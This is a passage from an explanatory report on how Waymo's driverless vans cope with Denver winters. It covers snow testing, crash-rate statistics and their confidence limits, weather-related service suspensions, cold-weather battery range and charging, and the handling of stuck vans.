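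Waymo describes its responses to low traction as "consistent" and "predictable". It has not published how its cars' speed on snow or ice compares with that of surrounding traffic, or how often they stop in a lane because of the road surface.

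## How Waymo tested for winter and what the tests show

In late October 2025, soon after its first cars reached Denver, Waymo published a four-step method for preparing them for snow. The company would define the winter conditions, design one system to handle them in any city, validate that system and then expand the service.

Waymo sorted winter roads into six types: icy streets, well-plowed roads, tire tracks, light dustings, falling snow and slush. This is a sensible start because a good average result across all six can hide a serious weakness in one. For example, a car might handle plowed roads and light dustings well but slide through stop signs on ice.

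Waymo decided against a separate winter system, writing that "the same Waymo Driver navigating foggy San Francisco can navigate snowy Denver". Fog gives the software practice with objects that are hard to detect, but it doesn't make the road slippery. The sixth-generation Driver drew on more than 100 million driverless miles, nearly all in cities without snow.

Waymo expands only after the system passes its Safety Framework, the company's internal process for approving new software and vehicles. Waymo was still validating the sixth-generation Driver for snow and ice a month later, according to its *From the road* (2025), which announced that its cars were starting to drive in Minneapolis. Waymo does not appear to have said since then when it finished this validation, or which of the six road types the system has passed.

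### Roads, closed courses and simulation

Waymo did its best-known winter road tests in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, upstate New York and California's Sierra Nevada. Sandy Karp told Westword that Waymo had tested in more than fifteen states by October 2025, and she called the winter trips "focused testing visits". The three winter locations get far more snow than Denver, so even a short visit is likely to include a storm.

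Road tests expose the car to real snow and to other drivers' odd behavior in it. But the testers can't choose the conditions, and a rare combination, such as a cyclist on a half-plowed street at dusk, may never come up. Much of the Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada is also thinly populated, so a car there encounters fewer parked vehicles and pedestrians than it would in Denver's Capitol Hill.

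Waymo uses closed courses to teach its system to recognize and respond to extreme events like losing traction on ice, which seldom happens in gentle road driving. On a closed course, engineers can make a car skid without endangering anyone. They can also repeat the same stop on the same ice with different software and measure the difference. Waymo has not published any such measurements, though a stopping distance from 25 mph on ice would be among the easiest winter results for outsiders to understand.

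Simulation lets Waymo practice winter driving all year. The company's example was a snowy Bourbon Street, modeled on the rare storm that hit New Orleans in early 2025. A simulator can run that scene thousands of times with a pedestrian in a different place each time. But the results depend on how slippery engineers make the simulated road and how they model the snow's effect on the sensors. If they set the grip too high, the car may pass a test that it would fail on the real street, and repeating the test won't reveal the mistake. Closed-course measurements can correct such errors.

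### "Tens of thousands" of snowy miles

Waymo's only public figure for its winter driving is "tens of thousands of miles in diverse, snowy conditions". It gave this in October 2025 and does not appear to have updated it, although its cars drove through another winter in several northern cities.

The phrase could mean from 20,000 to just under 100,000 miles. Waymo hasn't said how many of those miles the software drove and how many a person drove while the sensors recorded. It hasn't broken them down by road type or vehicle either. If the total were 50,000 miles, split evenly among the six types, each would have about 8,300.

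Fifty thousand miles is about as far as an average American drives in four years, and few people ever drive that much in snow. It is a small distance for Waymo, though. The Colorado Sun reported that the company had driven 220.6 million driverless miles as of March 2026, and by the end of June the total was 271.3 million. At that pace, the fleet covered 50,000 miles in a little over two hours.

### Denver's warm winter

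Waymo had hoped to add to this experience in Denver, but Westword reported in early March that the city was having its "hottest, driest winter in nearly a century". Official records support the "hottest" part. Denver averaged 39.6°F from December through February, its second-warmest winter since records began in 1872, behind 1933–34, which Denver7 lists at 40.1°F. Colorado as a whole had its warmest winter in 132 years of data.

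The winter was dry but far from a record, ranking as the 15th driest and the 20th least snowy, according to Unofficial Networks (2026), which drew on National Weather Service data. Denver's first measurable snowfall came on 29 November, the second-latest date on record, according to CPR News' *2025 was one of the warmest years on record for Colorado* (2025).

The table shows Denver's weather from December 2025 through May 2026. Its figures come from the National Weather Service's *Denver Monthly Weather Summary December 2025* (2026) and the agency's summaries for January through May 2026.

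| Month | Snowfall | Normal snowfall | Average temperature compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 6.6 in | 6.6 in | +11.1°F |
| January 2026 | 6.6 in | 6.4 in | +2.7°F |
| February | trace | 7.6 in | +9.4°F |
| March | 10.5 in | 8.8 in | +10.0°F |
| April | 3.4 in | 6.2 in | +2.4°F |
| May | 5.8 in | 1.4 in | +0.5°F |
| Total | 32.9 in | 37.0 in | |

Over these six months, Denver got 89% of its normal snow. The reports of a snowless winter came out after the bare February and before the spring storms, which brought more snow than December, January and February combined. KYGO (2026) reported that 8.5 inches fell on 6 March. That remained the season's largest storm in the official record, since April and May each had less snow in total.

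Waymo's streets also get more snow than the official gauge at the airport records. Westword quotes the National Weather Service as saying the western and southwestern suburbs get 65 to 70 inches a season, well above the airport's 47.

Waymo had more snow to work with than the headlines suggested, but it melted quickly. From December through March, Denver had 64 days that reached 60°F; the previous record was 42. March was the warmest on record, and the temperature reached 87°F less than three weeks after the big storm. Waymo's cars probably had some good chances to drive in fresh snow and slush, but they had few chances to drive on old, packed snow or between weeks-old snowbanks. Temperatures still fell to −6°F in late January and 5°F in mid-March, which would have tested the heaters and batteries.

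The timing also limited what Waymo could learn. Its cars were still mapping the city in December, so the software can't have driven through much of that month's snow. From January through March, the airport recorded 11 days with measurable rain or snow. If a dozen cars each drove 100 miles on each of those days, they covered about 13,000 miles. That would add usefully to the "tens of thousands" of miles, but Waymo has not published a figure for Denver.

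### What one city's snow can teach cars in another

Waymo responded to the warm winter by saying that Denver's snow hardly mattered. "What one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet," the company told Fish, whether the vehicle is in a Minneapolis snowstorm or a record freeze in Florida. It also cited heavy lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast.

Waymo has an advantage over human drivers here because it can train its software on recordings from Minnesota and install the result in every car. A person who learns to drive on ice in Minnesota can't pass that skill on to a newcomer in Denver. The software's ability to recognize slush or ignore snowflakes in the lidar data should carry over well to other cities, because snow produces much the same sensor data wherever it falls.

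Winter testing in one vehicle only partly carries over to another. Waymo's Minneapolis fleet began as a mix of Jaguars and Zeekr vans, so only some of its winter driving applies directly to the Ojai. The Florida freeze could test batteries and door mechanisms, but it would do little to prepare the software for snow.

A Waymo representative told PhillyVoice (*Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*, 2026) that the company was learning "how each city responds to snow". This implies that winter testing in Minneapolis can't fully prepare a car for Denver. Minneapolis stays frozen for long periods, whereas Denver's snow melts and refreezes, and the two cities leave different streets unplowed.

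Waymo's cars can have trouble in unusual weather even in a city where they have driven extensively. The company had driven more than 82 million driverless miles in the San Francisco Bay Area by June 2026, but in November several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets and blocked traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### The March videos

On 3 March 2026, Waymo released videos of its cars driving in wintry conditions in Denver, Detroit, Houston, New York City, Philadelphia and Washington, D.C. PhillyVoice described the Philadelphia car as traveling along a lightly dusted Market Street that plows had just cleared, and described the roads in New York, Denver and Detroit as more difficult.

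The videos are better evidence than a written assurance that the cars can drive on some snowy city streets. A viewer can check whether a car keeps a steady course through slush and leaves room for other road users, and an expert could learn from how it positions itself when snow hides the lane markings.

A short clip can't show how often things go wrong. Suppose a specialist had to take over once per mile on average, a terrible rate. If the takeovers came at random, about 37% of one-mile stretches would still have none, so Waymo could easily fill a video with smooth driving. At one takeover every ten miles, 90% would have none. Waymo chose which clips to release and did not publish the number of miles or takeovers behind them. The footage also doesn't cover the biggest storm of Denver's season, which came three days after the release.

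### Waymo's national safety record

Waymo has far more data on driving in good weather. Its safety page compares the crashes of its driverless cars with those of human drivers in five metropolitan areas, and the results through June 2026 are impressive. Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if it hurt anyone, inside or outside the car, regardless of who was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
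|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 1,023 injury crashes at the benchmark rate. Waymo's cars had about 182, or 841 fewer. Waymo said in a September post that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, which assumes that each prevented crash would have hurt at least one person. Waymo's cars also had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than the benchmark.

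Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo excludes freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people never report to police. These choices are reasonable, and the company's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. The wide range of benchmarks in the table suggests that the weighting matters a lot.

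According to Waymo's safety page, its cities "do not have appreciable snow fall", so neither the Waymo data nor the human benchmark includes snow. The totals also combine all generations of the Waymo Driver, and the older Jaguars must have driven most of the miles.

Waymo's smallest improvement over human drivers was in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from human drivers, and they made up nearly half of its injury crashes. This is worrying for winter because rear-end crashes are the type in which Waymo most depends on other people to drive well, and ice makes that harder for them.

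### The insurance institute's analysis

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used a different method and reached a similar conclusion about ordinary conditions. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 977 incidents that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that weren't on a public road, weren't crashes or happened while a person was driving.

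They then read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. This corrects for Waymo having to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore. Only 22% met that standard. Sixty-four of those involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles.

That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. This agreement makes the overall result more convincing, though the institute still relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions.

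Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the two rates were about the same, but Waymo had only two crashes there in half a million miles, too few for a meaningful comparison.

The Colorado Sun misread one finding in a way that made the technology look worse. It reported that the automated vehicle was neither the striking vehicle nor the main contributor in two-thirds of crashes, but in the study, two-thirds is the share of police-reportable crashes that happened in driverless operation. Automated vehicles were the striking vehicle in 14% of the police-reportable crashes, and the researchers judged them to be the main or possible main contributor in 14%.

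Waymo's cars also ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but with only 13 of these crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher.

In the study, 62 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on dry roads and two on wet ones. None happened on snow or ice, but the cars hardly ever drove in such conditions, so this is little evidence of how they would handle a Denver winter. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo operates in future. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, described the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

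### How little a clean snow record would prove

Suppose Waymo's test cars drove 50,000 snowy miles without an injury crash. Waymo hasn't published its crash record in snow, so this is a generous assumption. The Poisson distribution, which Waymo also uses for its own confidence intervals, gives the chance of seeing no crashes in N miles when the true rate is λ crashes per mile:

P(no crashes) = exp(−λN)

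A clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any crash rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting exp(−λN) to 0.05 gives a limit of λ = 3.0/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Over 50,000 miles, the limit is 60 injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmark is 3.77, so 50,000 clean miles would be compatible with a car that had injury crashes up to 16 times as often as people do.

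| Snowy miles with no injury crash | Highest rate still possible, per million miles | Compared with the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 150 | 40 times as high |
| 50,000 | 60 | 16 times as high |
| 100,000 | 30 | 8 times as high |
| 800,000 | 3.75 | about equal |
| 4.5 million | 0.67 | 82% lower |

An average human driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Competent drivers and many bad ones would probably have a clean record over that distance. A single crash would raise the upper limit on the crash rate from 60 to 95 per million miles.

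The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the benchmark comes from cities with little snow and human drivers, too, crash more often on slippery roads. If the human rate in snow were five times as high, at about 19 crashes per million miles, Waymo would need only about 160,000 miles without such a crash to show that it was no worse, which is still more than "tens of thousands".

The specialist in the driver's seat during testing is a bigger problem, because a timely takeover can prevent a crash that the software would have had. The specialist can also cause a crash that the software would have avoided, as may have happened in Denver in January. A crash-free test record therefore reflects the combined performance of the car and the specialist. Takeovers are more informative, since Waymo could replay each one in simulation to estimate what the car would have done by itself. Waymo does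 not appear to have published how often specialists took over in snow.

Waymo says it decides when a car is ready using its Safety Framework, which tests the hardware, the driving and the operations against set criteria, and uses crash counts afterward to check that decision. This is reasonable, since no company could collect millions of driverless miles in snow before its first driverless trip in snow. Waymo has also used methods that need far fewer miles. In one, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

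A similar study of winter crashes in Colorado would be much stronger evidence than a video if the simulated roads were as slippery as the real ones, but Waymo has not published one. Its criteria may well include demanding winter tests, but without the results, outsiders have to trust the company's judgment.

The public service could eventually provide the missing data. Waymo's national mileage in spring 2026 works out to roughly 150 miles per car per day. At that rate, fifty vans in Denver would drive about 7,500 miles a day and need 107 snowy days to reach 800,000 miles. Denver normally has about 21 days with measurable rain or snow between December and March, so this would take about five winters, or slightly less if snow stays on the roads between storms. Three hundred vans could do it in 18 snowy days. Detroit could add more miles, since Waymo began driverless testing downtown there in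 October (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). All these estimates assume that Waymo keeps its cars on the road when it snows.

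## When bad weather stops the service, and how the fleet is run in the cold

In a snowstorm, a Waymo's software can stop the car if it can't continue safely, or Waymo's staff can suspend rides across the whole city. The software responds within seconds to what the car detects nearby, while staff can act a day ahead, using forecasts, official warnings and reports from the fleet.

### When one car stops

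A self-driving car that can't safely continue tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. On a dry street, this usually means pulling over to the curb. The software makes the decision because a van with an iced-over sensor can't wait for a remote worker to assess the problem.

According to TNW, Waymo has compared a vehicle pulling over in bad weather to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. The comparison works for a cloudburst or a hailstorm, which may pass in twenty minutes. But snow can fall on Denver all day, and a van that waited for it to stop could run down its battery.

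A stop doesn't have to end the trip. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) relays the account of Edward Frazer, who spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay, a few miles apart, during the San Francisco floods of 18 November 2026. The car pulled over more than ten times as it met flooded streets, and each time it tried again. Frazer couldn't reach Waymo's support staff and guessed that too many other riders were calling. He had taken about 500 Waymo rides and rated this one the worst by far.

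Something similar could happen to a rider in a Denver storm. The rider would be sitting in a stopped van and could ask for help, but may not get an answer for a while. If the van is at the curb, the rider can get out and walk, but that is much worse at 10°F than in San Francisco rain.

Snow also reduces the number of good places to stop. Plowed ridges and parked cars may leave a van nowhere to stop except the travel lane, and on ice the drivers behind it need several times their normal braking distance. Driving slowly to a cleared parking lot could then be safer than stopping immediately, but only if the software starts looking for a place while the van can still detect its surroundings and steer well enough to get there.

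### When Waymo suspends a city

Waymo told Westword in March 2026 that it watches conditions in its cities in real time and adjusts its operations to match. The most drastic adjustment is a full suspension. On the morning of 18 November, Waymo had already taken some cars off San Francisco's streets because it was tracking a storm, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents compiled from press reports.

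Running fewer cars limits how many can get stuck at once and how many riders call for help. *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025) quotes Jeffrey Tumlin, the former head of San Francisco's transit agency, who wants regulators to ask how many robotaxis are reasonable for a given hour, place and kind of weather. Waymo has a few dozen vans in Denver, so it hardly needs to cut the number on the road this winter, but it would need to if it had hundreds.

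City officials can influence the decision too. When Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before the Thanksgiving storms, Mayor Daniel Lurie announced that the company had "agreed" to do so (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Waymo called its decision proactive. Both can be true if the city suggested the pause and Waymo accepted, but it is unclear from either statement who proposed it.

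Waymo tells customers about a suspension through the app. In its notice on Christmas Day 2025, it cited a National Weather Service flash flood warning. Waymo does not appear to have published a rule for riders already aboard when a suspension begins. Letting each car finish its trip if the route is still passable seems the sensible default, since the alternative is to leave people at a roadside in the storm.

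The vans then have to drive back through the same snow, so waiting until one gets stuck to suspend service would be too late for the others. Denver's service area was about 60 square miles at launch. If it were a square with a depot in the middle, the corners would be almost eight miles away by street, or about 46 minutes at 10 mph. Vans would also need time to finish their current trips, so Waymo would have to suspend service more than an hour before the streets became undrivable.

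### How bad the weather has to be

Waymo wrote in an October 2025 post that it expands with "clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate based on local conditions". The post gives no snow depth, visibility, wind speed or temperature at which the cars stop, so Denver residents can't use it to predict from a forecast whether the service will run.

A single limit based on snow depth could stop the vans on the wrong days, because two inches of slush at noon can be easier to drive on than half an inch that has melted and refrozen by evening. But Waymo could publish a few measures together, or list its past suspensions with the conditions at the time.

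The usefulness of the service depends heavily on the weather limit chosen. Last winter, a rule of stopping for storms of eight inches or more would have halted rides in Denver for only one storm, on 6 March. A rule of stopping on any day with measurable rain or snow would have halted them on 11 days from January through March. In a normal winter, Denver has about 21 such days between December and March. If the service also stopped on the day after each one, it could be down for up to 42 days out of 121.

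Waymo apparently plans to operate through the winter. The Colorado Sun confirmed in a 2025 fact-check that the company was preparing to carry passengers in Denver's winter months. Waymo argues in a post that riders need reliable transport most in winter, when waiting or walking outside is least appealing. By that reasoning, a suspension takes the service away when people most want it.

Waymo's most specific public explanation for stopping service concerns rain. For the Thanksgiving pause, it cited severe storm forecasts, unusually high tides and public safety advisories. It also said San Francisco officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, according to ABC News. If Waymo applies the same reasoning in Denver, its vans will stop whenever a blizzard leads officials to tell residents to stay home. That rule makes sense for the worst storms, when most people would have little use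 for a taxi.

It would not cover an ordinary four-inch snowfall, when Denver goes to work as usual. Waymo may also stop earlier than the public does. Lurie advised residents to use Monday 23 November for errands and holiday travel before the worst of the weather, but Waymo had already shut down its service at 4 a.m. that day.

Curtis Walker, the atmospheric researcher in Boulder, told The Denver Gazette (2025) that people shouldn't expect a Waymo to take them to the ski resorts along Interstate 70 in a snowstorm anytime soon.

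### Weather limits in European law

In the European Union, a company can't keep its weather limits entirely private. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the terms on which authorities approve automated driving systems for sale. As TNW explains, Article 2(16) counts environmental restrictions as part of a system's operational design domain, so weather limits are part of what the authority approves. Under Annex II, a system that reaches those limits has to perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", pulling over or stopping to bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

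In Denver, Waymo could tighten its own weather limits after a bad storm or loosen them before a busy weekend without telling anyone. Under the European rules, a company would breach its approval if it drove in conditions outside the approved domain, however confident it was in its latest software.

Still, the regulation would leave some questions open for Denver riders. It governs when the car stops, but the company could suspend service across a city much sooner. An approved limit can also be vague. Waymo's written limits in California excluded driverless operation when snow or ice was "widespread", a word that two reasonable people could apply differently to the same street. The European system is also untested on real snow, as TNW notes that no approval so far describes a Bavarian winter.

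### Six suspensions in twelve months

Waymo's record in storms mostly involves water. These six suspensions, one of them caused by a power cut, show what leads the company to suspend service.

| Start | Place | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2025 | San Francisco | Cars halted in traffic during a power cut |
| 25 December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Flash flood warning |
| 21 May 2026 | Atlanta | Car trapped in floodwater |
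| 21–22 May 2026 | Four Texas cities | Forecast of severe weather |
| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Cars stalled at flooded streets |
| 23 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast of storms and very high tides |

The power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says it affected nearly one-third of the city and attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage's scale and the number of dead signals. Small reports that some driverless cars stopped in the middle of traffic and made the gridlock worse. Weather did not cause this outage, but a spring storm could cause one in Denver, because wet snow on branches brings down power lines. The vans could then face slick streets and dark signals at the same time.

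Waymo paused its San Francisco service on Christmas morning in response to an official flash flood warning. It told KTVU that the warning was critically severe and that it was coordinating with city officials and emergency managers (*Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). Rides had resumed by the next day.

The May 2026 recall covered cars that might not stop for a flooded lane. On 20 May, soon after Waymo filed the recall, a downpour and clogged drains flooded parts of Atlanta, and an empty Waymo drove into standing water and got trapped. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the same flood submerged several ordinary cars.

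The Washington Times (2026) mentions several Waymos in trouble that day, rather than one. It also reports that passenger Rachel Knudsen said her car got past one pool of water, then hit a second without slowing as much as she expected. Her story is more worrying because the car was carrying a passenger.

Waymo was still working on further software changes for flooded roads, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. So it suspended service to keep the cars away from the water. Quartz (2026) reports that service stopped in Dallas and Houston as a precaution before forecast storms, and that it also stopped in Austin and San Antonio. AP's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* describes a Texas forecast that also included large hail and strong winds, which Denver gets in spring too.

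By November the cars were making the opposite mistake. At about 10:20 a.m. on the 18th, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Julia Daniel, a bystander, filmed it and complained that the car was sitting in the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Another Waymo was out of action at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. The flood was severe, reaching about three feet in part of the Mission District, and firefighters rescued two people from their cars.

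Stopping kept the Oak Street car out of the water, but it sent other drivers toward deeper water. A minimal risk condition for one vehicle can raise the risk for others on the street. The stop may be connected to the recall, since software that is less likely to enter water will stop more often in front of it. Waymo hasn't confirmed a link, and the car may have stopped for another reason.

Waymo suspended the service at around 11 a.m. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) attributes the decision to heavy rain and local flooding. The suspension covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay, and Waymo said it would end when road conditions improved, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Five days later, Waymo stopped the service before the storm instead of during it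 and gave no end date, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026).

Each of the three precautionary suspensions in the table came within five days of a suspension that followed a visible failure. Some of this is because bad weather tends to come in runs, and three cases are very few. But it looks as though Waymo tolerates less risk just after a visible failure. If so, the first snow suspension in Denver may depend less on how much snow falls than on whether a van failed earlier that week.

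### What floods can teach about snow

The most useful lesson from the floods is that cars running the same software tend to get stuck at the same time, so support lines and recovery crews get all the calls at once. The same should be true on ice.

Waymo's existing procedures should also work for a blizzard. The company already watches forecasts, runs fewer cars, talks to city officials and tells customers through the app. The Texas and Thanksgiving suspensions show that it will give up revenue because of a forecast alone.

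Floodwater collects in low places, many of them known in advance, and a car can often drive around it. Snow covers every street in the service area, so a detour doesn't help. Unlike deep water, though, most snow is drivable at low speed. A car should refuse to enter a flooded underpass, but it should usually slow down and keep going in two inches of snow. If the software treated snow the way the November cars treated water, cars would stop all over Denver.

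Floods also come with clearer warnings than refrozen snow does. A flash flood warning is an official alert about a danger to life, so Waymo has an obvious trigger for stopping service. Light snow that refreezes after sunset may bring no alert at all, yet it can produce the slickest roads of the week.

Ending a suspension is also harder, because Denver's shaded side streets can stay icy for days, while water usually drains within hours. Waymo promised in Atlanta to resume only once it was entirely safe, and applying that strictly in Denver would keep the vans parked for much of January. Reopening main streets first and side streets later would make more sense, but Waymo does not appear to have said whether it can reopen only part of a city.

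### Denver's late snow in 2026

By the start of December, the driverless vans had had almost no snow to drive in in Denver. Lockley (2026), in *Two West Waves Bring Heavy Snow to the Mountains*, reported on 2 December that the city was still waiting for its first measurable snowfall of the season, which normally comes around 19 October. The latest on record came on 10 December 2021. A day before Lockley's report, Focal News' *Denver Nears Record for Latest First Measurable Snow as Winter Stays Away* (2026) had called the wait the second-longest on record.

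The previous autumn's first snow, on 29 November 2025, had been the second latest on record until then. Waymo's two autumns in Denver have therefore included two of the three latest first snowfalls since records began, which gave it less opportunity to practice in early-season snow.

Waymo took the specialists out of its Denver cars in July, and the city's last measurable snow before then fell in May. So up to 2 December, by the official record, no Waymo had driven itself through measurable snow in Denver without someone in the driver's seat, though the official gauge could have missed a dusting on a street at the city's western edge. Two feet of snow fell on parts of the Colorado mountains in November, but the vans don't go there.

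On 5 December, Rhodes (2026), in *Snowstorm Weather Forecast In Colorado*, relayed a forecast of 5 to 8 inches of snow in Denver by the end of the weekend. A storm of that size would be a proper test, because it would bury the lane markings while most of Denver would still expect to get around. There appears to be no public account yet of whether the vans have run normally, slowed down or stayed in the depot when it snows in the city.

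### Range and charging in the cold

A taxi that waits and crawls through city traffic loses more of its range to heating than a car on a highway does, because its heater runs longer for each mile driven. A three-kilowatt heater adds perhaps 13% to the energy an electric van uses at 60 mph, but about 60% at a city average of 10 mph, including stops.

The table shows this calculation for an Ojai with a 93-kilowatt-hour battery, assuming the van uses 0.35 kilowatt-hours per mile to move and a steady 1.5 kilowatts for its computers and sensors. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, and Waymo has not published its own figures.

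| Cabin heating | Total power at 10 mph | Hours on a full battery | Miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 kW | 18.6 | 186 |
| Heat pump, 1.5 kW | 6.5 kW | 14.3 | 143 |
| Resistance heater, 3 kW | 8.0 kW | 11.6 | 116 |

Waymo's cars average roughly 150 miles a day nationally. On these assumptions, an Ojai could cover that on one charge in mild weather, but on a cold day, with either kind of heater, it would have to return to the depot mid-shift to recharge. If the battery holds 76 kilowatt-hours, as InsideEVs believed, the range with a resistance heater drops to 95 miles. The real loss could be larger, because a cold battery also delivers less of its stored energy and the van's wide doors let warm air out at every stop.

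Charging is also slower in the cold. Charging a cold lithium-ion battery too quickly can deposit metallic lithium on one of its electrodes and permanently damage the battery, so the car limits charging power until the battery warms up. Adding 60 kilowatt-hours takes 24 minutes at 150 kilowatts and 72 minutes at 50 kilowatts. Over 12 hours, one charger could serve 30 vans at the higher rate but only 10 at the lower. A depot with just enough chargers for September could have too few in January.

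Taxis have an advantage in the cold because a van that has been driving all day has a warm battery, unlike a private car that has stood outside overnight. Warming a cold battery also takes little energy. A 500-kilogram battery needs about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, or 3% of its capacity, to warm by 20°C. It is harder to restart service after a long suspension, when the whole fleet has gone cold and Waymo wants it back on the road together. Keeping the vans plugged in during the storm would solve most of this problem, if the depot has enough plugs.

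Waymo told Westword in March that it was still optimizing charging cycles for freezing temperatures, and told PhillyVoice that the aim was to keep the vehicles at peak efficiency. It gave neither publication a figure for lost range or added charging time.

### Clearing the vans

Heaters and wipers keep the sensors clean on the road, but people have to clear snow from the rest of the van. Eight inches of fresh snow on a roof of six square meters weighs around 120 kilograms. If the van brakes hard, that snow can slide forward over the windshield and the front sensors, and it is too heavy for a small wiper to push off.

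Sweeping snow off a van might take ten minutes. Fifty vans would need about eight hours of work, which a few people could finish before the morning rush, but three hundred would need fifty hours. Parking indoors avoids this work and also protects the sensors from hail, but it costs more, and Waymo does not appear to have said how many of its Denver vans are parked indoors. Road salt and grit mean the vans need more washing, and riders bring in slush on their boots, so the cabins also need more cleaning when the crews are busiest.

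### Snowbanks and side streets

A ridge of plowed snow between the van and the sidewalk is a minor obstacle for a healthy adult but a serious one for someone with a wheelchair, a stroller or a bad hip. A human driver sees the ridge and pulls forward to a gap. PhillyVoice reported that Waymo's cars could already identify and steer around snowbanks, but that the company was still improving where they stop.

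For now, riders share the job of finding a clear place to stop. Waymo's Sandy Karp said people can set their exact pickup and drop-off points in the app. If they arrive to find a snowbank outside the door, they can tap a "pull ahead" button or ask support to move the car to a clearer spot. This is a reasonable solution for one rider, but it is weaker during a storm, when hundreds of people may want their cars moved and support may be as hard to reach as it was for Frazer.

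The Ojai's sliding doors help in snow because a snowbank close to the van can't jam them. But the low step that makes boarding easy in summer puts the cabin floor below the top of a big snowbank.

Side streets are a bigger problem than snowbanks. Cities plow their main roads first and may not plow a quiet residential block at all in a modest storm. The van might climb a slight hill on such a block at 8 a.m. but fail on the same hill later, once tires have polished the snow. Waymo is trying to align its operations with road maintenance, which suggests that it wants to route around uncleared blocks.

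The simplest approach would be to meet riders at the nearest plowed street. This would keep the vans out of most trouble, but riders would have to walk over icy sidewalks, and people who can't manage the walk would lose the service. A dispatcher for human taxis faces the same trade-off, but a human driver can get out and help a rider walk to the car.

### Recovering a stuck van

If a van is spinning its wheels at a curb in Denver, someone has to go to it, because remote staff can't push, shovel or spread sand. Waymo's local crews can drive the van away only if they get more traction than the software did.

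The time needed to free stuck vans depends almost entirely on the size of the fleet. Suppose one van in ten gets stuck in the same hour, and a crew needs 45 minutes to free each one, including the drive there on bad roads. In a fleet of fifty, five vans are stuck, and two crews can free them all in a little over two hours. In a fleet of three hundred, thirty are stuck, and the same two crews need more than eleven hours. Waymo would have to hire more crews as the fleet grows or suspend the service sooner.

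Passengers in a stuck van need heat while they wait for rescue. On the earlier assumptions, a parked van running a resistance heater and its computers would draw about 4.5 kilowatts, so one with a fifth of its charge left would last around four hours. That is long enough for most rescues in a small fleet, but in a large fleet the last vans would run out of charge before help arrived. Sending vans out with a bigger reserve on snowy days would be an easy precaution, though they would spend even more time charging. A van stuck on a narrow street can also block the plow needed to free it.

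## Where the cars go in Denver and how the area was set to grow

Waymo's Denver service covers the middle of the city. When it opened on 1 September 2026, invited riders could go from Coors Field to Cherry Creek, but not to the airport, the mountains or most of the suburbs.

### From three neighborhoods to 60 square miles

In July, Waymo did not say how large an area its employees would ride in. The Colorado Sun reported only that the area covered some neighborhoods, including RiNo, Baker and Cherry Creek. These are north, south and southeast of downtown, so even the first driverless trips could have been several miles long.

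Chris Bonelli gave the first figure for the initial area on 18 August, telling The Colorado Sun that it was "approximately 50 square miles". On his map, the area stretched from where Interstate 25 meets US 36 in the north to the University of Denver in the south. Its western edge touched parts of Sheridan Boulevard, and its eastern edge reached Central Park.

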